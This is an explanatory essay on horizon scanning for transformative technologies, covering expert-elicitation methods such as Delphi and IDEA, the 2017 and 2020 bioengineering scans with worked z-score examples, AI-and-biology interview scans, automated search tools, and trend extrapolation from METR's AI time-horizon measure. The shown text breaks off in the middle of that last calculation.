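# Horizon scanning for transformative technologies, and preparing rules, norms and defences before they mature

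## What horizon scanning is and why longtermists do it

Horizon scanning is a systematic search for emerging developments that could matter greatly but are not yet widely recognised. Governments, medicines regulators, conservation biologists and research centres all practise it, often by asking a group of experts to propose candidates, debate them and cut the list to a handful worth watching. The European Medicines Agency scans for therapies that regulators will need to evaluate, while people who worry about the fate of civilisation look for transformative technologies, which could change society on the scale of the industrial revolution, for good or ill.

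Many of these people are longtermists, who hold that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. They are concerned above all with global catastrophic risks, which are risks of serious harm on a global scale, and especially with existential risks, which could end humanity or permanently destroy its potential. The technologies that worry them most, in biology and artificial intelligence, are dual-use, meaning they can be used for both good and harm. A blanket ban would therefore give up large benefits, while a rule written after the first disaster would come too late to prevent it. Longtermists scan the horizon to gain time to prepare a better response than either.

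### One technology through four methods

The term "horizon scanning" is used loosely. Greely (2022), in *Governing emerging technologies*, says it probably comes from the title of a 1995 article by Bill Gates, and finds no settled definition since. The UK Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to futures thinking and foresight* defines it as a systematic examination of information about threats, risks, emerging issues and opportunities "beyond the Parliamentary term". Cuhls (2019), in *Horizon Scanning in Foresight*, complains that clients confuse scanning with foresight as a whole, which also includes dialogue, strategy and advice on decisions. Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) distinguish exploratory scanning, which searches for the first signs of something new, from issue-centred scanning, which tracks an issue already identified.

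A single case makes the differences from neighbouring methods easier to see. Human germline genome editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that later generations may inherit the change. Ethicists had discussed the idea since the 1960s, but without urgency, because nobody knew how to do it. Then in June 2012 Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier published a way of editing DNA with CRISPR, a tool far cheaper and easier to use than its predecessors. A horizon scanner could have contributed by noticing that an old hypothetical had become a practical question. Doudna and some colleagues did this in January 2015, at a meeting of fourteen academics in Napa Valley, California. They endorsed research on human cells but opposed germline editing until researchers had shown it to be safe and society had approved it. Greely, who was one of the fourteen, concedes that CRISPR was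 arguably too established by then to count as on the horizon.

Forecasting means giving a probability or date to a defined event. A forecaster in 2015 might have estimated the chance that a child would be born from an edited embryo before 2020. The answer could be checked, and in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of girls from edited embryos. But somebody first has to think such a question worth asking. A forecast can also give an exact date without being a good one. The Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* recounts that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extrapolated population growth and calculated that humanity would crush itself to death on 13 November 2026.

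Scenario planners describe possible futures without assigning probabilities to them. *The Futures Toolkit* (Government Office for Science, 2024) recommends an exercise that produces four stories about different futures. Officials then check how a policy would fare in each. For germline editing, clinics might treat only severe inherited disease in one story, rich parents might buy enhancements abroad in another, and an early accident might discredit the field in a third.

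Technology assessment works out the probable effects of a technology that has already been identified. The US National Academies did this for genome editing in a February 2017 report, as did Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics in reports of 2016 and 2018. Greely counts these reports as horizon scanning too. That seems too broad, since everyone in the field already knew after the Napa meeting that germline editing deserved attention.

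### From RAND to the existential-risk institutes

The oldest tool still in use is the Delphi technique, which researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, developed in the 1950s. Experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds. This is a form of structured expert elicitation, a set procedure for collecting and combining expert judgements so that rank, loudness and conformity distort them less. MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative ran a three-round Delphi on AI in late 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), the panel judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. Losses above $100 billion were enough to count as a catastrophe, and a single severe hurricane can cause losses that large. The organisers supplied the 24 categories, so the study assessed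 known risks and was unlikely to identify new ones.

Governments came to horizon scanning through technology assessment. A committee of the US House of Representatives was using that term by 1967, and in 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment to provide "early indications" of what new technologies would do. The office produced more than 750 reports. Although its twelve-member board was split evenly between the two chambers and the two main parties, a new Republican majority in the House removed its funding in 1995.

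Britain built its version inside the civil service. After the official Jon Day reviewed the government's scanning in 2013, the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science set up a joint team in March 2014 (Cabinet Office, *Introduction to the Horizon Scanning Programme team*, 2014). By 2016, every Whitehall department did some scanning, according to Civil Service Quarterly's *Horizon scanning* (2016). Greely also lists Switzerland, the Netherlands and Singapore as countries that tie horizon scanning to general policy-making.

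Another model came from conservation biologists, who publish scans of emerging issues. *Scanning horizons in research, policy and practice*, a chapter from that tradition, describes exercises that go on to assess whether an issue matters for policy, whether anyone can act on it, and whether it needs continued monitoring. CSER's researchers took part in global conservation scans for 2016 and 2017. They have also worked on scans of bioengineering, global public health and, with the World Health Organization, dual-use research.

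CSER belongs to a small group of academic centres that made catastrophic risk a subject of its own. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the best known of them, the Future of Humanity Institute, at Oxford in 2005. The university initially approved it for three years, and it lasted nineteen. Its staff helped start work on existential risk, longtermism, AI governance and information hazards, which are risks that arise from spreading true information. Anyone publishing a list of dangerous possibilities has to consider these hazards. The Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Its former members blame "administrative headwinds". *Oxford University close Elon Musk funded humanity institute*, in the Oxford Times, quotes a university spokesperson who mentioned only a review of how best to organise research. Oxford's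 Global Priorities Institute, which worked on the philosophy and economics of the long-term future, closed at the end of July 2025.

CSER still operates, now as part of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, and its director in 2026 is S. M. Amadae. Its first postdoctoral researchers arrived in September 2015, and it has fourteen full-time staff, according to its *About us* page. Outside the universities, the Centre for Future Generations chose advanced AI, neurotechnology, biotechnology, climate intervention and quantum technology as the technologies European Union policymakers should focus on in the 2024–2029 political cycle (*Five emerging technologies to act on now*).

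Funding has grown much faster than the institutes. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to AI safety and security in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its post *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Its biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million so far in 2026. Little of this looks like horizon scanning, because the funder's staff have already decided which two fields matter most and are paying for work on them.

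### Beckstead and Ord's argument

Beckstead and Ord (2014) set out the reasoning behind such priorities in *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, a chapter in the annual report of the UK Government Chief Scientific Adviser. They grant that technology has been very good for people. British life expectancy doubled from about 40 to 80 years over a century and a half, even with deaths from industrial accidents included. But they worry that this record may not contain the most important risks.

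Beckstead and Ord first estimate an upper limit on the risk of human extinction from natural causes. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural hazards had a 1 in 500 chance of wiping out the species each century, the probability of surviving this long would be (1 − 1/500)^2,000, or about 1.8%. The survival of *Homo erectus* for some 18,000 centuries suggests an even lower risk, nearer 1 in 5,000 per century. At that risk, the probability of surviving so long is about 2.7%, not below 2% as Beckstead and Ord say, but the difference is unimportant. One can object that members of an extinct species could not make this calculation, so human survival is weaker evidence than it looks. They do not address this objection, though it applies less to the figure they cite for mammals generally, a median of 2.2 million years per species.

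There is no such reassurance for human-made dangers. Nuclear weapons have existed for less than a century, and President Kennedy later put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. That estimate is one man's recollection, and a nuclear war would not necessarily cause extinction. Still, it is hard to expect 500 more centuries like that one to pass safely.

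Beckstead and Ord then argue that coming technologies may be as dangerous or worse. In 2001 Australian researchers modified mousepox, which is normally not lethal in mice, and accidentally produced a strain that killed 60% of them, including animals immune to the original. By 2003 another team had produced a strain that killed 100%. Such work takes much less knowledge and equipment than building a nuclear weapon. Beckstead and Ord had thinner evidence on AI. In a 2012 survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 29 replied, and the median respondent gave an 8% chance that human-level systems would turn out "extremely bad". A 2009 panel of leading researchers had been sceptical of radical outcomes. They had limited trust in both sources, and concluded only that nobody could rule the risk out and that governments should therefore include it in their scans. Almost no risk can be ruled out, so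 much depends on their further condition that a risk have some baseline of scientific plausibility.

Markets and governments tend to neglect such risks. Safety from extinction is a global public good. Everyone benefits whether or not they paid for it, so markets undersupply it and even a large country has reason to let others pay. Precautions are speculative, which makes agreement hard. The burdens of regulation fall on particular industries and regulators, while the benefits are spread thinly and mostly invisible. People usually learn to manage a technology by trial and error, but they can't do that when the first error may cause extinction. Many of the people who would benefit are not yet born, so they have no vote.

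Only the point about people not yet born depends on longtermism. In a world of eight billion, a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone now alive amounts to about eight million expected deaths, and any government would take that seriously for the sake of its living citizens. Some current estimates are far higher. *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (CBS News, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. This is a personal judgement, but even if it were a hundred times too high, the expected deaths would still be about eight million.

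Longtermism adds a reason to treat the death of everyone as vastly worse than the death of nearly everyone, to care about dangers that will arrive after everyone alive today is gone, and to spend well beyond what the lives of present people would justify. Philosophers dispute how much difference this makes. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley's paper on how much governments should pay to prevent catastrophes, listed by the Global Priorities Institute, is subtitled "Longtermism's Limited Role", and David Thorstad has challenged the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. Someone who agrees with Thorstad can still accept most of Beckstead and Ord's case for scanning.

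### Why five to ten years

Scanners often look for technologies that will have their effect in five to ten years, but the window varies. The European Medicines Agency looks three to ten years ahead, according to *Horizon scanning at EMA*. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology chose the next five years for its *Horizon Scan 2024*, while the Government Office for Science tells officials to look ten or twenty years ahead, or more.

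A lack of evidence limits how far ahead scanners can look. Technologies combine in ways that people cannot predict far in advance, and Greely doubts that anyone who saw the first general-purpose electronic computer in 1945 would have believed a prediction of the smartphone. The same was true of germline editing over a shorter period. In the 2000s, a horizon scanner could have pointed to laboratory embryos and some slow, expensive editing tools, but could have said little more than that someone might combine them one day. From 2012, scanners had a working method to examine.

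The near limit comes from lead time, the time between starting work on a rule, norm or defence and having it in force. After the Napa meeting, the US National Academies took two years to produce their full, non-binding report. Thirteen months after the report, He Jiankui transferred edited embryos into women's uteruses. The 2015 meeting gave just over three years' warning of that transfer, and a scan that caught CRISPR on publication would have given nearly six. By the time a technology is a year or two away, its backers have invested money and expectations in it, which makes it harder to steer. This is half of what David Collingridge called the control dilemma, that a technology is easy to steer only while its effects are unknown.

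Small organisations can manage with less lead time. The organisers of iGEM, a synthetic biology competition, discussed gene drives (genetic elements that spread through a wild population faster than ordinary inheritance allows) at a safety meeting in September 2015. *iGEM and Gene Drives* reports that when a team from Minnesota arrived with a gene-drive project in 2016, the safety committee had already been through the main issues and could write a policy quickly. Legislatures usually can't change rules within months, as a competition can. This is a problem for AI, where Coefficient Giving now plans for the possibility that transformative systems arrive within a few years. On that timeline, governments no longer have ample time to prepare, and those that want new laws have to start work before they know exactly what the laws should address.

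### Finding, preparing and protecting

Early warning is useful only if somebody acts on it, so the work has three parts: finding the technologies that matter, preparing rules and norms for them, and building defences that still protect people if someone breaks the rules.

People around the world already look for emerging technologies, but Greely complains that their findings have little effect because few people outside the commissioning body read the reports. He proposes a standing Horizon Scanning Group with at least ten full-time professionals, mostly with doctorates, and ten years of guaranteed funding. Each year it would publish a report on perhaps five technologies, assessing how plausible each is, when it is likely to arrive and what impact it could have, and making fairly specific suggestions for action. He estimates the cost at $5–10 million a year, at most about 1% of what Coefficient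 Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

A horizon-scanning group would be affordable, but choosing who should run it is harder. A group that answers to one government could be shut down, as the Office of Technology Assessment was, and other countries might not trust it. An international group could stall as its members pressed their own concerns. Greely leans towards national science academies or a respected charity as the parent organisation. He acknowledges that the benefit of advance attention is "more a hope than an empirically demonstrable proposition". His main example is the Napa meeting. It did not deter He Jiankui, but Greely argues that it gave scientists a shared position from which to condemn him almost unanimously. Greely helped to create that position, and nobody can observe how the world would have reacted without it.

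Even a widely read scan would not settle who should respond. *Coordinating Technology Governance*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, proposes a separate body for this, a Governance Coordination Committee. It argues that no single agency can govern a field as varied as synthetic biology or AI. Both the scan and the committee are forms of anticipatory governance, which means building the capacity to manage a technology while it is still being developed. The OECD describes this as working earlier in the development process, with funders, researchers and civil society as well as regulators. A government can prepare without restricting a technology immediately by adopting a trigger rule, a commitment made now that takes effect only when a stated capability or event is observed.

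Protective technologies cover cases where rules fail or people ignore them. They lower the risk from another technology by making it safer, defending against it or replacing it. The scientists who raised the fatality of engineered mousepox to 100% also found therapies that could protect mice from it. Advocates of differential technology development, who try to influence the order in which technologies arrive, would want the therapies developed before the virus.

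## How to run an expert scan

Most of the scans that CSER's researchers run are based on the Delphi technique. In a classic Delphi, the experts answer privately and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds, but never meet. This keeps them from deferring to the most senior person, but it also means they can't ask a colleague to explain an odd answer. A newer version, the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), keeps the private answers and adds a discussion between rounds.

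Kemp, Adam and colleagues, in *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, describe an IDEA exercise in enough detail for another group to copy. They looked for "novel, plausible and high-impact" issues in biological engineering and cut 83 candidates to 20.

### The 2020 bioengineering scan

A panel of six experts recruited 38 participants from six continents. The panel looked for a balance of plant science, medicine, industry and biosecurity, and made sure about half the group had not taken part in a 2017 scan. Each participant submitted two to five issues. After the organisers merged duplicates, 83 remained.

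Participants then had about three weeks to privately give every issue a combined score for plausibility, novelty and impact, from 0 to 1,000. Each issue had to get a different score, so nobody could give 500 to everything unfamiliar. They also recorded whether they had heard of each issue before. The organisers standardised the scores, ranked the issues and kept the top 41.

At least two participants, called "cynics", did background research on each of these 41 issues so that the proposer would not be the only person at the meeting who knew the subject. In the 2017 scan, the cynics were usually not specialists in the topic. *Scanning horizons in research, policy and practice* explains that outsiders bring fewer preconceptions and that the specialists will speak up anyway.

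Twenty-five of the participants met in Cambridge on 9 October 2019. They discussed each issue for about ten minutes, or nearly seven hours in total. The person who proposed an issue had to stay silent until at least three others had spoken. After each discussion, everyone scored the issue again, still privately. The group settled on a final list of twenty because the scores in the top half were close together and clearly above those in the bottom half.

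The organisers considered asking for separate scores on plausibility, novelty and impact, and for estimates of uncertainty. They decided against both, because the extra scores would add work for little benefit and experts judge their own uncertainty badly. As a result, a low score is hard to interpret, because it may mean that an issue is far-fetched or that everyone already knows about it.

The 2017 scan (Wintle, Boehm and colleagues, *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*) followed much the same steps. It started with 27 participants from Britain and the United States and cut 70 issues to 34 and then to 20. The two scans' final lists overlap surprisingly little.

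| Expected to matter | 2017 scan | 2020 scan |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | Artificial photosynthesis for biofuels; enhanced photosynthesis in crops; new kinds of gene drive; human genome editing; defence agencies' research | Outsourced laboratory work; crops for changing climates; designing proteins by function; philanthropists' influence on research; regulation of DNA databases |
| In 5–10 years | 3D-printed body parts and tissue engineering; microbiome-based therapies; vaccines and medicines grown in plants; illegal drugs from engineered organisms; altered genetic codes as firewalls; automated design and testing; biology as information science; information security in automated laboratories; effects of the Nagoya Protocol on genetic resources; corporate espionage and biocrime | Agricultural gene drives; neuronal probes for new senses; distributed drug manufacturing; engineered viruses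 that kill bacteria; genomics combined with computing; engineered farm microbiomes; plants that clean soil; edible vaccines; personalised medicine such as cell therapies |
| Beyond 10 years | Small makers disrupting drug markets; platform technologies against pandemics; problems with species-based lists of dangerous organisms; new ownership models; protecting the bioeconomy's infrastructure | Bio-based materials; plants that emit pest-control signals; malicious neurochemistry; enhanced carbon sequestration; pig organs for transplant; governance of cognitive enhancement |

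### Why the organisers don't average raw scores

People use a scale of 0 to 1,000 differently. One expert spreads scores from end to end, while another squeezes everything between 490 and 540. In a plain average, the first expert's preferences would swamp the second's. Both scans therefore converted each expert's scores to z-scores:

z = (score − that expert's mean score) ÷ that expert's standard deviation

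The standard deviation measures how widely the expert's scores spread. Suppose three imaginary experts score four issues from the 2020 list, with z-scores in brackets:

| Issue | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Raw average | Average z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agricultural gene drives | 1,000 (1.60) | 510 (0.00) | 620 (0.00) | 710 | 0.53 |
| Malicious neurochemistry | 200 (−0.53) | 540 (1.60) | 660 (1.57) | 467 | 0.88 |
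| Edible vaccines | 400 (0.00) | 500 (−0.53) | 610 (−0.39) | 503 | −0.31 |
| Pig organs | 0 (−1.07) | 490 (−1.07) | 590 (−1.18) | 360 | −1.10 |

Expert A's mean is 400 and the standard deviation is 374, so gene drives get a z-score of (1,000 − 400) ÷ 374 = 1.60. Expert B's mean is 510 and the standard deviation is only 18.7, so neurochemistry also gets (540 − 510) ÷ 18.7 = 1.60. Two of the three experts put neurochemistry first. It comes first on z-scores but third on raw averages, because A's low score outweighs the other two experts' preference.

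This correction can go too far. Expert B may have given the four issues similar scores because they seemed about equally good, and the z-scores would then make a slight preference look strong. This matters less when each person scores 83 issues, since few people will find them all equally good.

### What the discussion changed

Eleven of the final twenty issues, including four of the final top five, had ranked outside the top twenty in the first round. Picking twenty of the 41 shortlisted issues at random would have produced about ten such issues (20 × 21/41 ≈ 10.2), so a high first-round rank gave a shortlisted issue no visible advantage. Kemp and colleagues conclude that deliberation shifted people's views. Either the discussion outweighed nearly everything people had thought beforehand, or the first scores contained a lot of noise. Thirteen participants also missed the workshop, so some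 of the movement may reflect a smaller panel rather than changed minds.

The 2017 data suggest that noise played a part. Wintle and colleagues measured first-round agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, and got 0.15. The median correlation between two participants' rankings was 0.11. Both figures indicate weak agreement. Wintle and colleagues call it "substantial" and stress that it was highly significant statistically, but significance only shows that the agreement was unlikely to be pure chance. Weak agreement is understandable in a panel that the organisers chose for its variety, and averaging many score sheets cancels some of the noise. Even so, organisers should let plenty of issues through the first cut and shouldn't publish a list based only on an online survey. In 2017 participants could rescue issues that were about to be dropped,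 and they rescued two.

### Choosing the question and the people

The organisers have to decide how broad an issue may be before anyone submits one. Broad topics tend to outscore specific ones because they cover so much, but they are usually familiar and too vague to guide a decision. To show participants the right breadth, Wintle and colleagues circulated one example at five levels of detail. Dual-use research in general was too broad, and a single symposium on pausing gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous, was too narrow. They asked for something in between, such as the changing regulation of gain-of-function experiments, with the American moratorium as an illustration.

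Even so, discussion drifts towards broad themes. Participants in the 2020 workshop kept returning to seven, including inequality, climate change and the misuse of technology. These were clearly important, but officials could do little with them. The organisers reported them separately from the list.

The definition of the field also affects which topics make the list. In 2017 participants voted to drop brain–machine interfaces because they fell outside "biological engineering". The 2020 organisers used a wider definition, which let in neuronal probes and cognitive enhancement. Some of the change reflects new science, since the research behind the neuronal probes was less than three years old, but comparing the two lists could overstate how suddenly neurotechnology became urgent.

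Recruitment is harder to get right. The 2017 panel had nobody from outside Britain and the United States, and its members named China as the most serious gap, because much of the research there is hard to follow from abroad. The 2020 panel was more international, but most members still came from rich countries, and too few came from industry, communities and policymaking. The workshop then lost its participants from Peru, Zambia and Malaysia. A narrower group does have some advantages. Wintle and colleagues deliberately left out policymakers to keep the exercise small and close to the research, and suggested bringing them in afterwards.

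A panel's list doesn't always reflect its members' specialities. The 2017 panel's members worked more on food, agriculture and the environment than on health, yet their list leaned towards medicine. Half the 2020 panel was new and the list changed a great deal, but the definition and the science had changed too, so nobody can say how much of the difference came from the new members. Having two panels scan the same field in the same month would give a much better idea of how much membership matters, but it would require a second workshop.

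Organisers also choose between consensus and private judgement. Under IDEA, participants clarify what an issue means but don't try to agree on its merits, which protects them from pressure to conform. However, if half the panel considers an issue catastrophic and the other half considers it absurd, its average score will be middling, and it may be dropped without anyone noticing the split. Organisers who care about catastrophes should look at the spread of scores as well as the average.

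Both groups sorted their issues by when they expected them to become relevant. They didn't rank them, because small differences in score meant little, though a minister who can fund only three projects might prefer a ranking. Sorting by date isn't very precise either, and Wintle and colleagues call relevance within a period "subjective and fuzzy". They placed platform technologies for fighting pandemics more than ten years away, but within three years developers were testing COVID-19 vaccines built on such platforms.

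### Keeping the odd issues in

*Scanning horizons in research, policy and practice* warns that participants tend to favour well-known issues even when the organisers ask for new ones. It recommends firm chairing and using the "have you heard of this?" votes to exclude familiar topics. In 2020 the votes made little difference. An average of 71% of participants had heard of each issue on the shortlist, compared with 69% for the final list. This is less of a problem than it seems, because specialists may know about an issue years before a government does. But the 2017 list included human genome editing, more than two years after the Napa meeting discussed it.

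Filtering also has drawbacks. The 2017 organisers rejected extreme risks from small malicious groups because bioengineers already discussed them widely, and rejected xenobiology, the attempt to build life on unfamiliar chemistry, because it seemed too distant or difficult. They say their list contains the issues that best fitted their criteria, not necessarily the most important ones. Somebody concerned mainly with existential risk might care more about the rejected issues.

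The 2020 organisers tried to counteract this with devil's advocates. They secretly asked two participants to propose more speculative and transformative issues, and asked two others to argue against the prevailing view at the workshop. Six of the first pair's nine issues reached the shortlist and four (44%) made the final list, compared with 24% of all 83 issues. With only nine proposals from two people, the difference could easily be due to luck, or to the organisers having picked two imaginative people.

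It's also unclear how unusual the proposals were. On average, 68% of participants had heard of each one, hardly less than for the other issues. Kemp and colleagues note that the figure falls to 61% without the two best-known proposals, but removing the two best-known items would make any list look more novel. Still, the experiment cost almost nothing and the panel judged the proposals to be good, so other organisers should probably copy it.

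### Scanning by interview

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, uses a simpler design for the overlap between AI and biology, where a three-year cycle would be too slow. Teran's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026* draws on interviews and other discussions with 21 experts from universities, industry and policy in late 2025. The report, which NTI published in March 2026, presents Teran's synthesis instead of a scored list.

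Teran expected that over the following 6 to 18 months, AI agents would take over much of the routine analysis of biological data, and protein and genome models would need less laboratory testing. She also expected "closed-loop" systems, in which an AI designs molecules, has a robotic laboratory test them and refines them without waiting for a scientist. She thought that over two to five years, language models would probably run biological workflows at least as well as human experts, and researchers might specify a biological function in something like a programming language and leave AI and automated laboratories to produce it.

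The second scan, Teran's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), covers interviews up to the start of April 2026. Teran reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 had already designed and carried out 36,000 experiments in a closed loop with Ginkgo Bioworks. Her interviewees pointed out that automated laboratories could handle particular workflows but not the range of tasks a human researcher performs. They expected steady improvement and closer links between AI agents and laboratories over the next 6 to 18 months. Looking two to five years ahead, Teran singled out models that retrain continuously on the results of their own experiments, because their gains could compound quickly and be hard to reverse. She also covered policy, including an American bill on screening DNA orders.

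Interviews preserve disagreements that an average would hide. Teran reports that some experts considered genome models such as Evo revolutionary while others found them underwhelming, and that they disagreed on whether progress depends more on better data or better algorithms. But she doesn't say how many people held each view, and she gives no probabilities, so it will be hard to judge whether her expectations were right. In the second scan, fewer than six months after the first interviews, she judged that events were going "largely as expected", but the period of 6 to 18 months had barely begun, if at all.

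Even on this schedule, it was hard to keep up. The spring scan describes mostly incremental progress, but after Anthropic and OpenAI announced new models later in April, Teran had to add a section on "step-changes" in capability. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had solved 30% of a set of bioinformatics problems that had defeated a panel of experts. Teran says NTI will produce a new scan every six months. Short updates between scans would also be useful in a field that changes this quickly.

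### Automated searches

Software can search far more material than any panel can read. Since 2006, Australia has used the International Biosecurity Intelligence System, which gathers news, research and social media posts containing words such as "outbreak" or "dead". Registered users promote the useful items and discard the rest. *Scanning horizons in research, policy and practice* describes how the system picked up a report of oyster herpes virus at a British farm that had bought used equipment from a diseased farm in France. Users then learned that other failed oyster farms were selling their equipment abroad, and the Australian government began decontaminating all used aquaculture equipment on arrival. Few scans can be shown to have had such a direct effect on policy. But oyster herpes was already a known disease, so users only had to notice where it had appeared.

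Something that has no name yet is harder to search for. Analysts have tried mining scientific papers and patents for indirect clues, such as excited language or a growing number of acronyms. The growth in acronyms suggests that researchers have started to treat an idea as established.

Newer tools compare whole documents. Schmidt, Sharma and colleagues built two for health scanning at Britain's NIHR Innovation Observatory and describe them in *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval and artificial intelligence* (2025). SCANAR runs a batch of searches on Google News, removes duplicates and ranks the articles. AIDOC then helps a reviewer sort news, patents, clinical trials or papers. The reviewer marks at least three relevant documents, a language model converts every text into a list of numbers that represents its content, and the software moves the texts most similar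 to those marked to the top. The reviewer then marks more and repeats the process.

The developers tested AIDOC on twelve sets of documents from their own scans and four outside benchmarks. A reviewer who knew when to stop could skip about 65% of the documents and still find 95% of the relevant ones. With a statistical stopping rule, which a real scan would need, the share they could skip fell to about 20%. This is useful, but the test only measures how quickly the software finds what human scanners would have chosen anyway. Both tools may also be biased against unfamiliar ideas, because AIDOC favours documents that resemble those already chosen, and SCANAR favours articles that Google ranks highly and that turn up in several searches.

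*BackTrend* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether AI can spot important research early. It took 25 mature AI topics, such as large language models, and searched papers from 2019 to 2023 for narrower ideas that had started out rare and then grown. An idea counted only if its share of the topic's papers in 2024 was at least 20% above its earlier peak. Two researchers checked the 125 candidates that passed the automatic filters and ended up with 66 "weak signals". *BackTrend* then gave seven AI systems the name of each mature topic and asked them to identify its early signals, using only evidence from before 2024.

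The best system scored 10.1% on F1, a measure that combines the share of a system's answers that are right with the share of the signals it finds. No system covered more than 18.5% of the signals with ten predictions. More searching helped only up to a point. The systems often drifted off topic or gave answers that were too broad or too narrow, much as human participants do.

In some ways the test was easier than real horizon scanning, because the systems had information on which topics had become important. At least one of them, GPT-5.4, had probably also been trained on later research. But an answer could be a genuine early signal and still count as wrong because it had failed one of the filters. The low scores therefore don't prove that AI systems are useless for this work, but they shouldn't replace a panel yet. For now, AI systems are best used to suggest extra candidates for people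 to score, as the devil's advocates did.

### Getting the results to a decision-maker

A published list gives officials little idea of what to do next. CSER's *Emerging opportunities and risks associated with biological engineering* turns the 2017 scan into a short brief covering eleven of the twenty issues. The brief is much easier to read than the original paper, but it addresses policymakers "across a range of sectors", who must work out for themselves which issues are theirs and what to do about them. Jon Day's review of British government scanning had called for short outputs on specific subjects. It had also called for senior champions who would use the results in their own decisions, and a research centre can't supply those.

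An exercise on British biological security tried to solve this by involving officials from the start. The government had published a strategy in 2018 that called for a strong scientific base without specifying what research it needed. Kemp, Aldridge and colleagues (2021) set out to identify that research in *80 questions for UK biological security*. They invited 59 experts, and the 41 who agreed to take part included a parliamentarian and staff from five government agencies, among them the environment department, the Foreign Office and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. BioRISC, the Cambridge initiative behind the exercise, wanted practitioners and policymakers involved so that the questions would be practical as well as interesting.

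Participants consulted another 168 people and submitted questions, which the organisers merged into a list of 450. Thirty-two participants then voted for the best 10% of questions in each area they knew well. In July 2019, 35 participants met for a day and sorted the questions into gold, silver and bronze. In the final session, they demoted eleven of the 80 gold questions and promoted eleven others to replace them.

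Unlike in the bioengineering scans, participants in this exercise sought consensus and used majority voting only in the final session. This protects less against dominant personalities. But officials have more reason to use a list they helped to agree than one based on other people's average scores, so the trade-off seems reasonable for this purpose.

The organisers asked for questions with a subject, an intervention and a measurable outcome, but the results vary in how specific they are. One question, about which amino acid changes would let bird flu viruses spread between people, is specific enough for a funder to commission now. Another is just "How do we manage 'information hazards'?" Kemp and colleagues acknowledge that participants in such exercises prefer general questions. Their exercise also had no specialist in laboratory safety or antibiotic resistance, and no devil's advocates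 to push for unlikely but severe threats.

They cite Antarctic research as evidence that lists like this can change spending. An Antarctic scan reduced about 1,000 questions to 80, and a second project worked out what technology, access and money the research would require. National Antarctic programmes have since used the results to set goals and guide investment. The British exercise did not include a second stage to work out these requirements.

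The paper was also slow to appear. One of its questions is how Britain could implement a human quarantine and get people to comply. Participants chose it in July 2019, but the paper came out in January 2021, ten months after the country's first lockdown began. Perhaps the best argument for inviting officials to the workshop is that those who attended could have started on the question eighteen months before it was published.

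## How to estimate when a technology will arrive

The bioengineering scans sorted their issues into broad periods, such as "in 5–10 years". That is enough to decide what to watch, but a government deciding whether to start drafting a law this year needs a more precise estimate. Forecasters can extend a measured trend, list the problems that researchers still have to solve, survey experts, or post the question on a forecasting platform.

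### Extending a trend

Extrapolation needs a quantity that people have measured consistently for years, and a level of it that matters. If the quantity starts at H₀ and doubles every d months, its value after t months is:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

The time needed to reach a target H is therefore:

t = d × log₂(H/H₀)

Moore's law is the best-known case. Gordon Moore, a cofounder of Intel, noticed that the density of components on a chip was doubling roughly every year and predicted that the trend would continue, as The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* recounts. He later changed the period to two years, but growth continued for more than half a century.

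Forecasters apply the same idea to costs. In a Moore-type law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer, proposed a different rule in 1936, in which cost depends on experience. If the first unit costs C₁, the nth unit costs:

C(n) = C₁ × n^(−b)

Under Wright's law, each doubling of cumulative output cuts a technology's cost by the same fraction. When the exponent b is 0.32, that fraction is 20%, and the cost falls to a tenth after about ten doublings. That takes ten years if output doubles annually and twenty if it doubles every two years. Under Moore's law, cost falls at a constant rate over time. The two laws give the same forecast when output grows at a steady rate, but differ when someone changes that rate. Under Wright's law, a government can make a technology cheap sooner by placing large orders. Such orders make no difference under Moore's law,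 because cost depends only on time. Neither law helps forecast the arrival of a technology that nobody has made yet.

### A worked example from AI

The most closely watched trend in AI comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced its measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

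P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the value of t at which that probability is one half.

METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. Suppose a planner wants to know when a model will reach 160 hours, roughly a month of full-time work. The horizon has to grow by a factor of 13.3, which takes log₂(13.3) = 3.7 doublings.

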